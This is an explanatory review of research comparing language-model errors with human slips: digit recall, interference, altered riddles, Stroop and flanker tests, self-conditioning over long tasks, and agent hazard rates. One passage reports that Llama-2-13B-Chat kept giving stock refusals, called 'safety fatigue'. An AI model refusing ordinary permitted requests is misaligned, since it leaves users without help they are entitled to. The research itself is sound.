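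### Memory for lists and stories

In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, which ranged from the small Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks included repeating digits forwards or backwards, retelling a short story, and describing routes on a map studied earlier. The models came close to a perfect score on all ten. Every model repeated lists of up to twenty digits without an error, while people managed 6.88 digits on average.

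The comparison is unequal because people saw each digit briefly and had to remember it, whereas the list stays in a model's context window. A person who could keep looking at the list would also get twenty digits right. Still, the result means that someone checking a model's work has little reason to expect errors like those people make when they forget what they read a minute ago.

Wang and colleagues wanted models that could stand in for real users, who forget things. Telling the models to act like a participant in a psychology experiment didn't change their digit scores. Reminding them that people have limited memory and make mistakes lowered some models' scores to a more human level, but the errors still didn't look like the ones people make. The second row below is one of the models' answers, and the third is an invented answer that leaves out a single digit.

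| | Digits |
|---|---|
| List to remember | 6 7 2 6 0 8 2 7 4 9 9 |
| Model imitating a person | 6 7 2 6 8 8 2 7 4 9 9 |
| Answer with the 0 left out | 6 7 2 6 8 2 7 4 9 9 |

When the models made a mistake, they usually changed one or two digits in the middle of the list and kept the rest intact. Of their wrong answers, 87 percent had the right number of digits, compared with 55 percent of people's. After a wrong digit, the models also got the next one wrong less often than people did, 56 percent of the time compared with 71 percent.

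These two differences may have the same cause. If we compare the third row with the list position by position, leaving out the 0 makes five digits in a row wrong, because every digit after it moves one place to the left. People who lose digits will therefore produce shorter answers and longer runs of errors than models that swap digits.

The researchers also tried imposing a real memory limit by letting a model write notes in only four slots, a common estimate of how many items people can hold in mind, and making it answer from the notes alone. Its scores became much closer to people's, but it now tended to cut the list short, for example giving 3 1 0 3 4 for 3 1 0 3 4 1 3 1. After a wrong digit, the next was wrong 94 percent of the time. The models' errors therefore differed from people's in opposite directions when they pretended to forget and when they had actually lost the information.

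A model can also fail on information it hasn't lost. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) tested six open models from 2024. All of them repeated fifty digits almost perfectly, but when they had to reverse fifteen digits, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 83 percent. Most of the models still did much better than people, who can typically reverse about five. The models' errors can't have come from forgetting, since the digits stayed in their context throughout.

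### Interference from old information

People also have memory lapses without forgetting anything. Someone who uses the same car park every day may walk to yesterday's space, even though they could say where they parked this morning if they thought about it. Psychologists call this proactive interference, in which older information disrupts the recall of newer information. In retroactive interference, the newer information disrupts recall of the older.

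*Unable to Forget* (2025) tested models for proactive interference with a stream of entries in which later values replaced earlier ones, much as a series of messages might move a meeting from room 12 to room 7 and then to room 31. The models then had to give the latest value. *Learning to Forget* (2026) notes that the right answer came immediately before the question. Accuracy still fell towards zero as outdated values accumulated, dropping by about the same number of percentage points each time their number doubled. Telling the models to ignore the earlier values helped only a little.

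When there were few outdated values to interfere, the wrong answers clustered close to the right one. They spread out as the number of outdated values grew, and at the highest levels the models increasingly gave values that had never appeared. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) put such inventions at less than 1 percent in its tests of 39 models, where the typical error was giving an outdated value instead of the current one.

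In all 39 models, old information disrupted new information more than new information disrupted old. Experiments in which people learn pairs of words usually find the opposite, with people more likely to forget the first of two versions they have learned. A model is more likely to go back to the first version, so if somebody corrects a figure halfway through a long conversation, it is worth checking whether the model later uses the old one.

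How often this happens depends on how much outdated material there is. One of Wang and colleagues' ten tasks was very similar, with statements that somebody lives in New York and later that they have moved to Boston. The models did almost perfectly on it. Questions came after every two statements, and some of the models were newer, so a few updates probably cause little trouble.

*When Context Changes* (2026) describes a limit to the comparison with human memory. Psychologists distinguish between having a memory and being able to retrieve it, and interference in people affects retrieval. A model, however, can use an old statement even though both the old and the new one remain fully visible in its context.

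### Familiar riddles with a changed detail

The outdated values in these experiments came from the context. A model can also pick up something like a habit in training. Altering a famous problem can test whether that habit takes over, as the habit of driving home did for Norman's driver.

In one old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick by having him leave on Monday, which is three days after Friday. They altered 30 riddles in this way and gave both versions to nine models, ten times each. A hundred people each answered six of the questions.

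| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% correct | 50.7% correct |
| People | 50.5% correct | 80.5% correct |

In 91 percent of their errors on altered riddles, the models answered as if the riddle had a trick when it didn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted to most of the altered riddles, but each of the other eight models answered more than a third of them as if they had a trick.

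To test whether memorisation was the cause, the researchers gave each model the first 40 percent of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. When a model could recite a riddle, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version. This fits a capture error well, since a stronger habit also makes that error more likely.

The human results are weaker evidence about capture errors. The researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, and someone who has never heard of the cowboy has no stock answer to give by mistake. A fairer comparison would use people who know the original riddles by heart. They might do much worse, since many people who know the story of Noah answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark.

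Some of the altered riddles are also odd enough to make a trick seem likely. One asks what speaks with a mouth, hears with ears and has a body. Fascendini and colleagues allowed for this by accepting unexpected answers that made logical sense.

None of the nine models wrote out its reasoning before answering, which might have helped. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested prompts that asked for structured thinking. It gave 11 models 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants with different answers. The best models solved nearly all the originals but did much worse on the variants, often because they gave the original puzzle's solution. The prompts reliably improved results but didn't close the gap.

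*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested models on famous puzzles that people had edited to make the solution trivial. One was about how many lockers stay open after a line of students has opened and closed them in turn. The edit made the usual calculation unnecessary, but Google's Gemini still gave the original answer, 10. The puzzle writers were told to try again whenever large models answered correctly, so the collection shows that such errors happen but greatly exaggerates how often.

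Reasoning can even cause the error. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) altered the medieval problem in which a pair of rabbits breeds every month, their offspring breed in turn, and the number of pairs grows as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. In the altered version, the first pair is permanently infertile, so there is only ever one pair. A model without reasoning answered correctly. A reasoning model considered the literal meaning, rejected it as trivial, concluded that the infertility must be temporary, and gave the usual growing numbers.

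These were models from 2025 and early 2026, but the problem persists. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 8 percent of the wrong answers still answered a familiar version of the question.

### Habit and probability

A human capture error requires a familiar setting, a changed detail and wandering attention. The altered riddles have only the first two. A model reading the cowboy riddle has no competing task, as a driver talking to a passenger does. The word "Monday" is in its input, and the calculation of every later token can use it.

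The problem is more likely that the word has too little influence. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues traced models' behaviour to the task developers train them to do, predicting text. Fascendini and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that models fall back on patterns that were frequent in training.

A frequent pattern can outweigh a detail that is plainly there. Suppose that text worded like the cowboy riddle leads to the trick answer 1,000 times for every time it leads to a plain one, and that "Monday" makes the plain answer 200 times likelier relative to the trick. The detail then cuts the odds in favour of the trick answer from 1,000 to 1 down to 5 to 1, so the model uses the detail but still gives the wrong answer about 83 percent of the time.

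Fascendini and colleagues argue that the models don't work out whether this particular question needs a trick. They say this is true whether or not assuming a trick is a sensible bet, given that questions that sound like riddles nearly always have one.

The difference in mechanism affects how these errors can be prevented. Norman's driver would probably have reached the fish shop if he had stopped talking before the junction, whereas a model has no distraction to remove. Emphasising the changed detail can make the correct answer more likely, but the emphasis has to outweigh everything else that favours the usual answer, which may be why telling models to ignore outdated values did so little.

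In the infertile rabbits example, the reasoning model noticed that the rabbits were infertile but explained this away and answered a different question. The result looks exactly like a capture error, but it was a mistake rather than a slip because the model had misinterpreted the question.

### Tests of attention and control

Psychologists have standard tests of how well people hold back an automatic response. In the flanker test, a person presses one button if the middle letter of a row is C and another if it is B. The row B B C B B is harder than C C C C C because the outer letters go with the wrong button. People still get 93 to 96 percent of these mixed rows right, but they take longer.

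The models that de Langis and colleagues tested got only 40 to 60 percent of the conflicting rows right, which is close to chance. Even when they answered correctly, they gave the right answer a lower probability than they did on rows without a conflict, which resembles people's hesitation.

The models may have had trouble finding the middle of the row, rather than being distracted by the outer letters. In a row without a conflict, every letter calls for the same button, so a model that uses the wrong letter still gets the answer right. Trouble finding the middle would therefore produce the same pattern of results as distraction, and one of the reasoning models produced text questioning which letter counted as the middle one.

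Written reasoning largely solved the problem, though the models wrote hundreds of tokens to do a task that takes people about half a second. Accuracy on conflicting rows rose from 47 to 91 percent for a small Llama model and from 64 to 98.5 percent for a larger Qwen model.

In the Stroop test, people see the names of colours in ink of a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink, and have to name the ink colour. Suketu Patel and colleagues gave this test to models as pictures of word lists, according to *AI fails classic attention test*, a news release from the journal PNAS Nexus. GPT-4o got 91 percent right with five words, 57 percent with ten and 15 percent with forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to twenty words and then fell to 24 percent at forty. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, which are newer but also no longer current, gave similar results. People work more slowly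 when word and ink differ but stay accurate on long lists.

According to Patel and colleagues, the models lapsed into reading the words. That would be a capture error. People are prone to the same error because they, like the models, have had far more practice at reading words than at naming ink colours. But models are also known to have trouble keeping track of positions in images, and a model that loses its place in a list of forty words will name the wrong colours without reading any of the words.

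The third test, card sorting, produced errors that clearly differed in form. The cards vary in the number, colour and shape of their symbols. Participants have to work out which of these to sort by from being told "right" or "wrong". The rule changes without warning every 10 to 15 cards.

| | Correct | Kept to the old rule | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adults | 77% | 12% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, usual instructions | 31% | 4% | 65% |
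| Llama 3.1 70B, with a strategy | 50% | 4% | 47% |
| Qwen2 72B, with a strategy under clear headings | 52% | 9% | 39% |

People's most common error is to keep using a rule that has just stopped working, as one would expect of someone with a habit. The models seldom made this error because they seldom settled on a rule. With the usual instructions, most scored close to the one in three they would get by picking a rule at random. Even when they were told to keep the rule if the last answer was right and switch if it was wrong, no model got much more than half the cards right.

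This is the opposite of what happened with the riddles. Models find it hard to override a pattern they saw thousands of times in training, but when they have only just worked one out from feedback, they may lose it by the next card. The models in the card test were small or old by today's standards, so the result may not hold for current ones.

### Typos in grid puzzles

LeGris and colleagues removed likely mis-clicks from their study of grid puzzles, but Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) kept them in *ARCANA*. They wrote 200 similar puzzles based on everyday things such as melting ice and stacked cups, and collected 1,659 answers from 80 undergraduates. One of the three researchers read every answer and marked it as a typo if it followed the right rule but had one or two wrong cells or blocks that didn't affect the rule.

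People got 58 percent of the answers exactly right, or 69 percent if answers with typos count as correct. So when people had the right rule, they made a typo in the answer about 15 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 10 percent for GPT-5.2 and 35 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures are rough because the models found the right rule far less often than people did, and not necessarily on the same puzzles.

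Many of the human typos resemble everyday mistakes. Participants drew an object in its new position but forgot to erase it from the old one, much as people leave the original in the photocopier. They also clicked on the wrong cell, picked a neighbouring colour or put a fish's tail one cell out of place.

Chen and colleagues show two typos made by models. In a puzzle about a fan, GPT-5.2 got three scattered cells wrong, much as a careless person might. In a puzzle about stacked cups, Gemini 3 Pro moved the whole upper part of a tower one cell to the right, splitting a cup in two. The researchers think a person would rarely do this because the split is so easy to see, and they suggest that models lack a visual check of their work.

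A simpler possible explanation is that people drew on a coloured grid, whereas the models wrote out rows of numbers. In numbers, the torn cup is one extra zero in each of the first thirteen rows. The error is obvious in the picture but easy to miss in the numbers, so a person typing the grid as numbers might make it too. Two examples and one rater are too little evidence to confirm this, but they suggest that a model's slips depend on the format it writes in, and that a checker may spot them more easily in another format.

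### Whether models notice

If models caught their slips as quickly as people often do, few of those slips would reach the reader uncorrected.

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* reports that when old information interfered with the models' answers, more than 97 percent of the wrong answers came without any sign of uncertainty. In this respect, the errors are more like human omissions than like pressing the wrong key. The models might still have recognised an error if asked, as GPT-4o did with its failed rhyme.

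A model can make these errors even when it recognises the test. Patel and colleagues once gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a picture of ten colour words with no instructions. It recognised the Stroop test and began naming the colours, but got three of the ten wrong.

Unlike other models, a reasoning model can correct an error in its working before it writes the answer. The flanker results suggest that this can help a great deal. But rechecking can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one, as it did with the infertile rabbits. In the card test, Qwen3-8B wrote in its reasoning that it had sorted by number and that the feedback was "correct", then wrote that the rule might have changed, although its instructions told it to keep a rule that worked. Other models repeated nearly identical steps when reversing a list of digits and never reached an answer. Correct working also doesn't help if the model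 then writes a different answer, as the smallest models in *Humanity's First Exam* did.

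## Experiments on long outputs and repeated steps

Experiments can look for three signs of human fatigue. Performance declines with time on task, as it did when people watched Mackworth's clock, and recovers after rest. Fatigue also affects unrelated work, so a person who hasn't slept does worse on many kinds of test. A model whose later answers are worse than its earlier ones shows at most the first of these signs.

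### How long tasks fail at constant accuracy

A long task can fail often even if the worker's accuracy never drops. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of earlier steps, and a single error makes the whole task fail. The chance of completing n steps is pⁿ, which falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln p steps.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps until success falls to half |
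|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |

At 99 percent accuracy per step, the worker fails most 100-step tasks, even though an error is as likely at the first step as at the hundredth. The table also shows that a worker who makes a tenth as many errors can handle tasks about ten times as long.

A success rate that falls as tasks get longer is therefore not evidence of fatigue. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write programs that simulate events in a 3D world. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, working in the Claude Code software, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on 13-step tasks as on short ones. If the score behaves like a success rate, a constant 85 percent chance of getting each further step right would produce the same drop over ten steps.

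Evidence of fatigue would be a fall in accuracy per step as the task goes on, which is a rising hazard rate. *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026) describes people's vigilance decrement in much the same terms. The later steps must also be no harder than the earlier ones, because harder steps would lower accuracy even without fatigue.

A model can still complete a long chain of steps if it is accurate enough at each one. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model worked through MD5, a procedure that computes a short fingerprint of a file, in 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. To have an even chance of getting 196 steps right, a model must be 99.65 percent accurate per step. The researchers made the process reliable by having the model repeat the basic operations and taking the most common result.

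### Self-conditioning

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task whose steps are all equally easy. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the researchers give it one of the words, and it has to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. If the total is 40 and the word is worth −12, the right answer is 28. If the model writes 30 instead and the next word is worth 5, 35 counts as a correct update, so an early error doesn't automatically make every later turn wrong.

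All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best one in the main comparison, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of 95.5 percent per turn would give that result, but accuracy fell as the turns went on. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over many turns when they did only one of these, but they made mistakes when they had to keep a total while looking numbers up.

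Accuracy could have fallen because the context had grown longer or because it contained more of the model's own errors. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with prepared ones, controlled the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the models were less accurate than on the first turn, so length explained some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added more errors, an effect they called self-conditioning. A plausible cause is that models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and wrong totals earlier in the text make another wrong total more likely.

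Larger models lost less accuracy as the task got longer. Those with more than 200 billion parameters (weights) were nearly perfect on turn 100 after an error-free history. But they still made more errors when the history contained errors, so larger size didn't eliminate self-conditioning.

Reasoning did remove the effect of earlier errors in this task. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate on turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because these models' later training rewards success at the task rather than a likely continuation, and because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model thinks about each turn afresh. The models' written reasoning didn't refer back to the old answers. Asking ordinary models to write out their steps didn't remove the effect, and asking models to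 recheck the total each turn had mixed results. Some ran out of context sooner because of the checking, and others made arithmetic errors while they checked.

The planted histories are also the best evidence that the decline isn't fatigue. The researchers prepared all 99 earlier answers, so the model had done no work before turn 100, and it still did worse. A person who takes over a colleague's error-filled ledger might copy the errors without being tired from writing it.

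### Wrong drafts and failed attempts

This fix has limits. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems along with one or two wrong solutions written by strong open-weight models. They told the reasoning models to check each solution before solving the problem themselves. The table shows accuracy on 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

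| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 19% |

The strongest models lost little accuracy, and none on some other sets of problems. The weaker ones lost a lot, even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong. GPT-OSS-20B's answers gradually got worse as it repeatedly revised them, whereas a majority vote over separate attempts improved as the number of attempts grew.

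Cheng and colleagues compared the structure of models' solutions to a puzzle where the solver has to make 24 out of four numbers. Solutions resembled a wrong draft more when the model had seen that draft than when it had started from nothing. They compare this to anchoring, in which a piece of information keeps influencing people's judgement after they have learned that it is wrong. Anchoring is a much better comparison than fatigue, because a single draft causes the effect before the model has done any work.

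Sinha and colleagues' reasoning models may have been unaffected by errors in their histories because those histories contained only totals, which the models could ignore. Cheng and colleagues' models had to examine a complete wrong solution to the problem they were solving.

Agents can get stuck in a similar way. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that use tools. Having a failed call and its error message in the transcript made every model more likely to write the same call again. In 19 percent of cases, an exact copy of the failed call became the model's top choice, though it had never been the top choice beforehand. Most of the effect came from simply having the text of the call in the transcript. The models could sometimes use the error message, but the tendency to copy was usually stronger.

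### Which parts of the work get worse

A tired person tends to get worse at everything, so one test for fatigue is whether the parts of a job decline together. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, keep a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model wrote a running count, copied a code in capitals and added two numbers. If the code had already appeared, the model had to report a duplicate instead of adding the numbers.

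Accuracy clearly fell in only one part of the task, recognising duplicates. The chance of a first error there was 0.2 percent per step before step 200 and 1.1 percent afterwards. The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps across 20 runs. Errors in copying and adding showed no clear increase, although the data can't rule out a doubling.

Even at handling duplicates, the model didn't get worse in general. Among codes that came back after 5 or 40 steps, it missed 7 of 120 in the first half of the run and 4 of 100 in the second. This comparison leaves out codes that came back after 150 or 300 steps, which were harder and could only occur later in the run. But the model wrongly reported more new codes as duplicates, rising from 1 of 3,860 in the first half to 39 of 3,740 in the second. By then there were many more old codes to confuse them with, so this looks more like interference from old information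 than like tiredness.

When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, but the copying and adding did not get clearly worse.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) found separate effects of errors and length in another repetitive task. The model gets a long string of the letters A, T, C and G, which stand for the building blocks of DNA, and has to swap A with T and C with G. Each letter's answer is independent of the others, so the researchers could make earlier right answers wrong, or wrong answers right, and have the model redo a later one. Earlier errors made later ones more likely, and the share of errors in the whole answer so far mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten letters.

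Longer answers also made errors more likely, but 95 percent of this effect had appeared after about 67 letters. When people do vigilance tasks, most of the decline in their performance also comes early and then levels off. The shape of this curve is therefore equally compatible with fatigue and with a burden that comes from the text.

Amit and colleagues found that, across the unedited answers to all their tasks, only about half of the later items were right when 15 percent of the earlier ones were wrong. Comparing the answers with the solutions position by position may account for some of this, because it exaggerates the effect of a skipped item, as it did with people's lists of digits.

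### The Fatigue Index

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, give the name "cognitive fatigue" to a gradual loss of coherence and reliability while a model is writing. They measure it after every token with a Fatigue Index:

FI = 0.40 · a + 0.25 · d + 0.35 · u

Here, the term a rises as the model's attention to the prompt fades, and d is the distance between the model's current internal state and its state at the end of the prompt. The term u is zero while the model's uncertainty about the next token is within a normal range, and grows when that uncertainty is too low or too high. Each term ranges from 0 to 1.

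Marwah and colleagues studied nine models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, though many of the results come from OPT-2.7B, an old model from Meta. The index was good at picking out the most repetitive quarter of the outputs, scoring 0.976 on one set of questions, where guessing would score 0.5. But uncertainty alone scored 0.954, and repetitive text is predictable, so part of this success follows from how the index is defined. Attention to the prompt, which has the largest weight in the index, scored 0.307 by itself, worse than guessing.

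Below 3 billion parameters, models trained to follow instructions became overconfident earlier than models without that training. At about 7 billion, the order reversed. Llama-2-13B-Chat was the exception to the pattern. It kept giving stock refusals, a behavior the paper calls "safety fatigue".

The outputs in these experiments were at most 120 tokens long, or fewer than a hundred words, and the index rose most steeply in the first five tokens, which is too early for a person to get tired. Two of the index's three terms would probably rise during a good answer as well. As the answer grows, the model has more text besides the prompt to attend to, and its internal state has to change for it to write anything new.

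A demonstration by some of the same researchers bears on whether anything like rest helps. In *Chatsparent*, Marwah, Pallagani and colleagues (2026) tried four remedies on the model Falcon-7B-Instruct. Two put the prompt back in front of the recent text, one adjusted the temperature, and one had the model "pause" to write a short check of its focus. The index fell from 0.36 to between 0.31 and 0.34.

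These figures come from a single question, and the paper reports the index and the running time but not whether the answer improved. Repeating the prompt is meant to increase attention to it, and changing the temperature affects uncertainty, so these remedies can lower the index without helping the reader. None of them is equivalent to rest, because even the "pause" adds text.

Neither paper tested whether the supposed fatigue spreads to unrelated work. Marwah and colleagues describe "fatigue" as an intentional analogy and say that their main validated result is detecting repetitive text. The index may be useful for that, but it hasn't been shown to measure fatigue.

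### Errors that breed errors

A model's errors can also affect what it writes later in the same answer. In *Reliability Scales Inversely* (July 2026), Chakrabarti had models of different sizes write long factual answers, then used a version of Claude with web search to check each claim. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, an unsupported claim made the next claim more likely to be unsupported, and the relative increase was greater in larger models. The second row of the table below can be derived from the other two.

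| How often the next claim was unsupported | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| After a supported claim | 74% | 29% |
| After an unsupported claim | 80% | 50% |
| Ratio | 1.08 | 1.71 |

The larger model made fewer errors after both supported and unsupported claims, so the title *Reliability Scales Inversely* makes the result sound worse than it is. The larger model's ratio is higher because its error rate fell further after supported claims than after unsupported ones.

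The models also made more errors towards the end of an answer. On one set of questions, the share of unsupported claims rose from 63 percent at the start to roughly 72 percent at the end for the smallest model, and from 11 percent to roughly 28 percent for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B's rate rose by more percentage points, but it was still far more accurate at the end than the smallest model was at the start.

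The later claims may contain more errors because they are harder, rather than because performance declines with time on task. A short biography tends to begin with the person's nationality and profession and mention minor prizes later. Errors may also come in runs because neighbouring claims concern the same obscure subject. Chakrabarti partly allowed for this by repeating the analysis on answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. This excluded answers with no supported claims, but an answer can still contain one well-known part and one obscure part.

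An experiment by Chakrabarti gives more direct evidence. A stronger model ran alongside the one writing the answer. Where the two disagreed strongly, Chakrabarti made the writing model less likely to choose words on which the disagreement was unusually large or small. The average disagreement stayed the same. In six models, the intervention removed 35 to 74 percent of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. Intervening only between an unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21 to 60 percent of the second errors.

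So what the model writes just after an error affects whether it makes another. But the intervention uses the stronger model's scores for every possible next word, so it could also prevent errors unrelated to the previous one. Sinha and colleagues' method tests self-conditioning more cleanly because it changes only the earlier answers.

### Longer reasoning and more variable errors

A model may also get less predictable as it works, even if it doesn't get less accurate. In January 2026, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by asking models the same questions many times, usually at least 30. They divided each model's error into two parts:

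error = bias² + variance

When answers are numbers, bias is the difference between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance of its answers from their average. The researchers' main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. Three imaginary solvers of 52 − 37 illustrate it.

| Answers | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
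|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 25 | 25 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 half the time, 25 half the time | 20 | 25 | 25 | 0.5 |
| 5 half the time, 25 half the time | 15 | 0 | 100 | 1 |

The first solver is like a child with a fixed subtraction bug. The third is never right, but its errors cancel out on average. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of the formula based on the probabilities of the options.

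The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors varied more on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers then split the attempts at each question into those with more than the median amount of reasoning and those with less. Errors still varied more among the longer attempts.

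This looks a little like a person's mind wandering as the hours pass, although the longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones. The researchers also did not set the length of the attempts, so an odd approach at the start may have caused both the extra steps and the unusual answer.

When the researchers controlled length by giving models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved, and the share of error due to variance fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Fatigue should have lowered accuracy and raised that share. Larger models made less variable errors on easy questions but tended to make more variable errors on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy.

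Averaging several answers divides the variance by the number of answers but doesn't change the bias. In the table, averaging would correct the third solver's answers but wouldn't improve the first's.

### Rest and a fresh context

A tired bookkeeper works better after a break because they are rested, even though the ledger still contains the same errors. A model doesn't change during a break, but it can help to start a fresh context without the earlier errors and clutter.

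Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns of the running-total task in the context of Gemma 3 12B, a Google model. The fewer turns they kept, the better the model's accuracy held up over a long run. This resembles recovery from fatigue, except that no time had to pass. Dropping old turns also suits this task unusually well, because the model needs only the last total and the list of words. If the last total is wrong, every later total will be wrong too, even if the model adds correctly from then on.

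In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a fresh context for every step of the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave the model only what it needed for a single move, and the system finished without an error.

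Fresh contexts weren't the only reason. For each move, the software kept drawing answers until one had k more votes than any other, and it discarded answers with signs of trouble, such as the wrong format. If a model is right with probability p and always makes the same wrong move when it errs, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the vote picks the wrong move about once in 96 million moves, which leaves roughly a 1 percent chance of an error anywhere in the puzzle. Without voting, the same model would probably fail within the first hundred moves. Fresh contexts keep the last move as easy as the first, and voting makes each move reliable enough to finish the puzzle. Voting fails in any position where the model is more likely to choose the wrong move than the right one.

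Cutting old text from the context isn't always enough to make long tasks reliable. *LEAD* (2026) compared this with splitting the work into separate steps, and found that splitting helped more. But a model given only one step can't easily detect an error in an earlier one, so the method in *LEAD* keeps a little of the surrounding work in the context and looks a few steps ahead.

A tired person is still tired when they move to another task, but a problem in a model's context does not carry over to a new conversation. Something similar can still happen within one conversation, since Serval's irrelevant text disrupted the count. That would be a reason to ask an unrelated question in a new conversation, even if the model has only just started work.

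A fresh context also loses useful information, so someone has to decide what to carry over, and that choice can affect accuracy a lot. In a shorter test with Serval's ledger and the irrelevant text, the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs, but in none when an exact statement of the last correct count came before each record. When this reminder was given only once, just after the first error, 5 of the 15 runs never got back to the right count, and 4 recovered for at least five steps but went wrong again later.

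Models can also carry wrong information forward. When Serval changed one entry to make the count ten too high, without adding any irrelevant text, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. A model starting in a fresh context could make the same mistake if its summary contains a wrong figure, so the summary needs checking before the work continues.

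## When agents fail during long tasks

In a laboratory task, researchers can control everything a model has seen before each step. Records of agents doing realistic work usually show only whether each attempt succeeded or failed in the end, so researchers compare short tasks with long ones to learn how performance changes during a task.

Much of this work uses data from METR, a research organisation that gives agents tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and measures how long people need for the same tasks. METR summarises each agent by its 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a person needs, not the time the agent takes, so an agent's hazard rate in this data is its chance of failing per hour of human working time.

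### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant hazard rate fitted METR's data about as well as the more complex curve METR had used. This is the constant-accuracy baseline with task length measured in hours instead of steps. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, which is the increase in task length that halves its chance of success.

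If the idea is right, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50 percent of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given how noisy the estimates were.

People's results didn't fit a constant hazard rate as well. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant rate predicts 6 percent success at twelve hours, but their success rate was still above 20 percent. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier errors. He also pointed out that the human data mixed people of different ability, which would make the curve fall more slowly even if each person had a constant hazard rate. In a footnote, he warned that mixing tasks of different difficulty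 could do the same to an agent's curve.

### Falling hazard rates

A slightly more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, allows the hazard rate to change:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, s sets the time scale, and κ sets the shape of the curve. The hazard rate is (κ/s)(t/s)^(κ−1). It rises with time if κ is above 1, as it would with fatigue, stays constant if κ is 1, and falls if κ is below 1. The table shows four agents that all have a 50 percent horizon of one hour.

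| κ | Hazard rate | Success on 6-minute tasks | Success on 1-hour tasks | Success on 4-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Rising | 98% | 50% | 0.4% |
| 1 | Constant | 93% | 50% | 6% |
| 0.6 | Falling | 84% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.37 | Falling faster | 74% | 50% | 31% |

Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data in January 2026. He estimated κ at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, according to Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). In February 2026, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because κ was clearly below 1 for every model. κ had also changed little as models improved, since the progress had come from a lower hazard rate at all times.

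Ord remained unsure about very short and very long tasks. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, and the two differ most at the extremes. The task length at which an agent is 99 percent reliable is one-twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on METR's.

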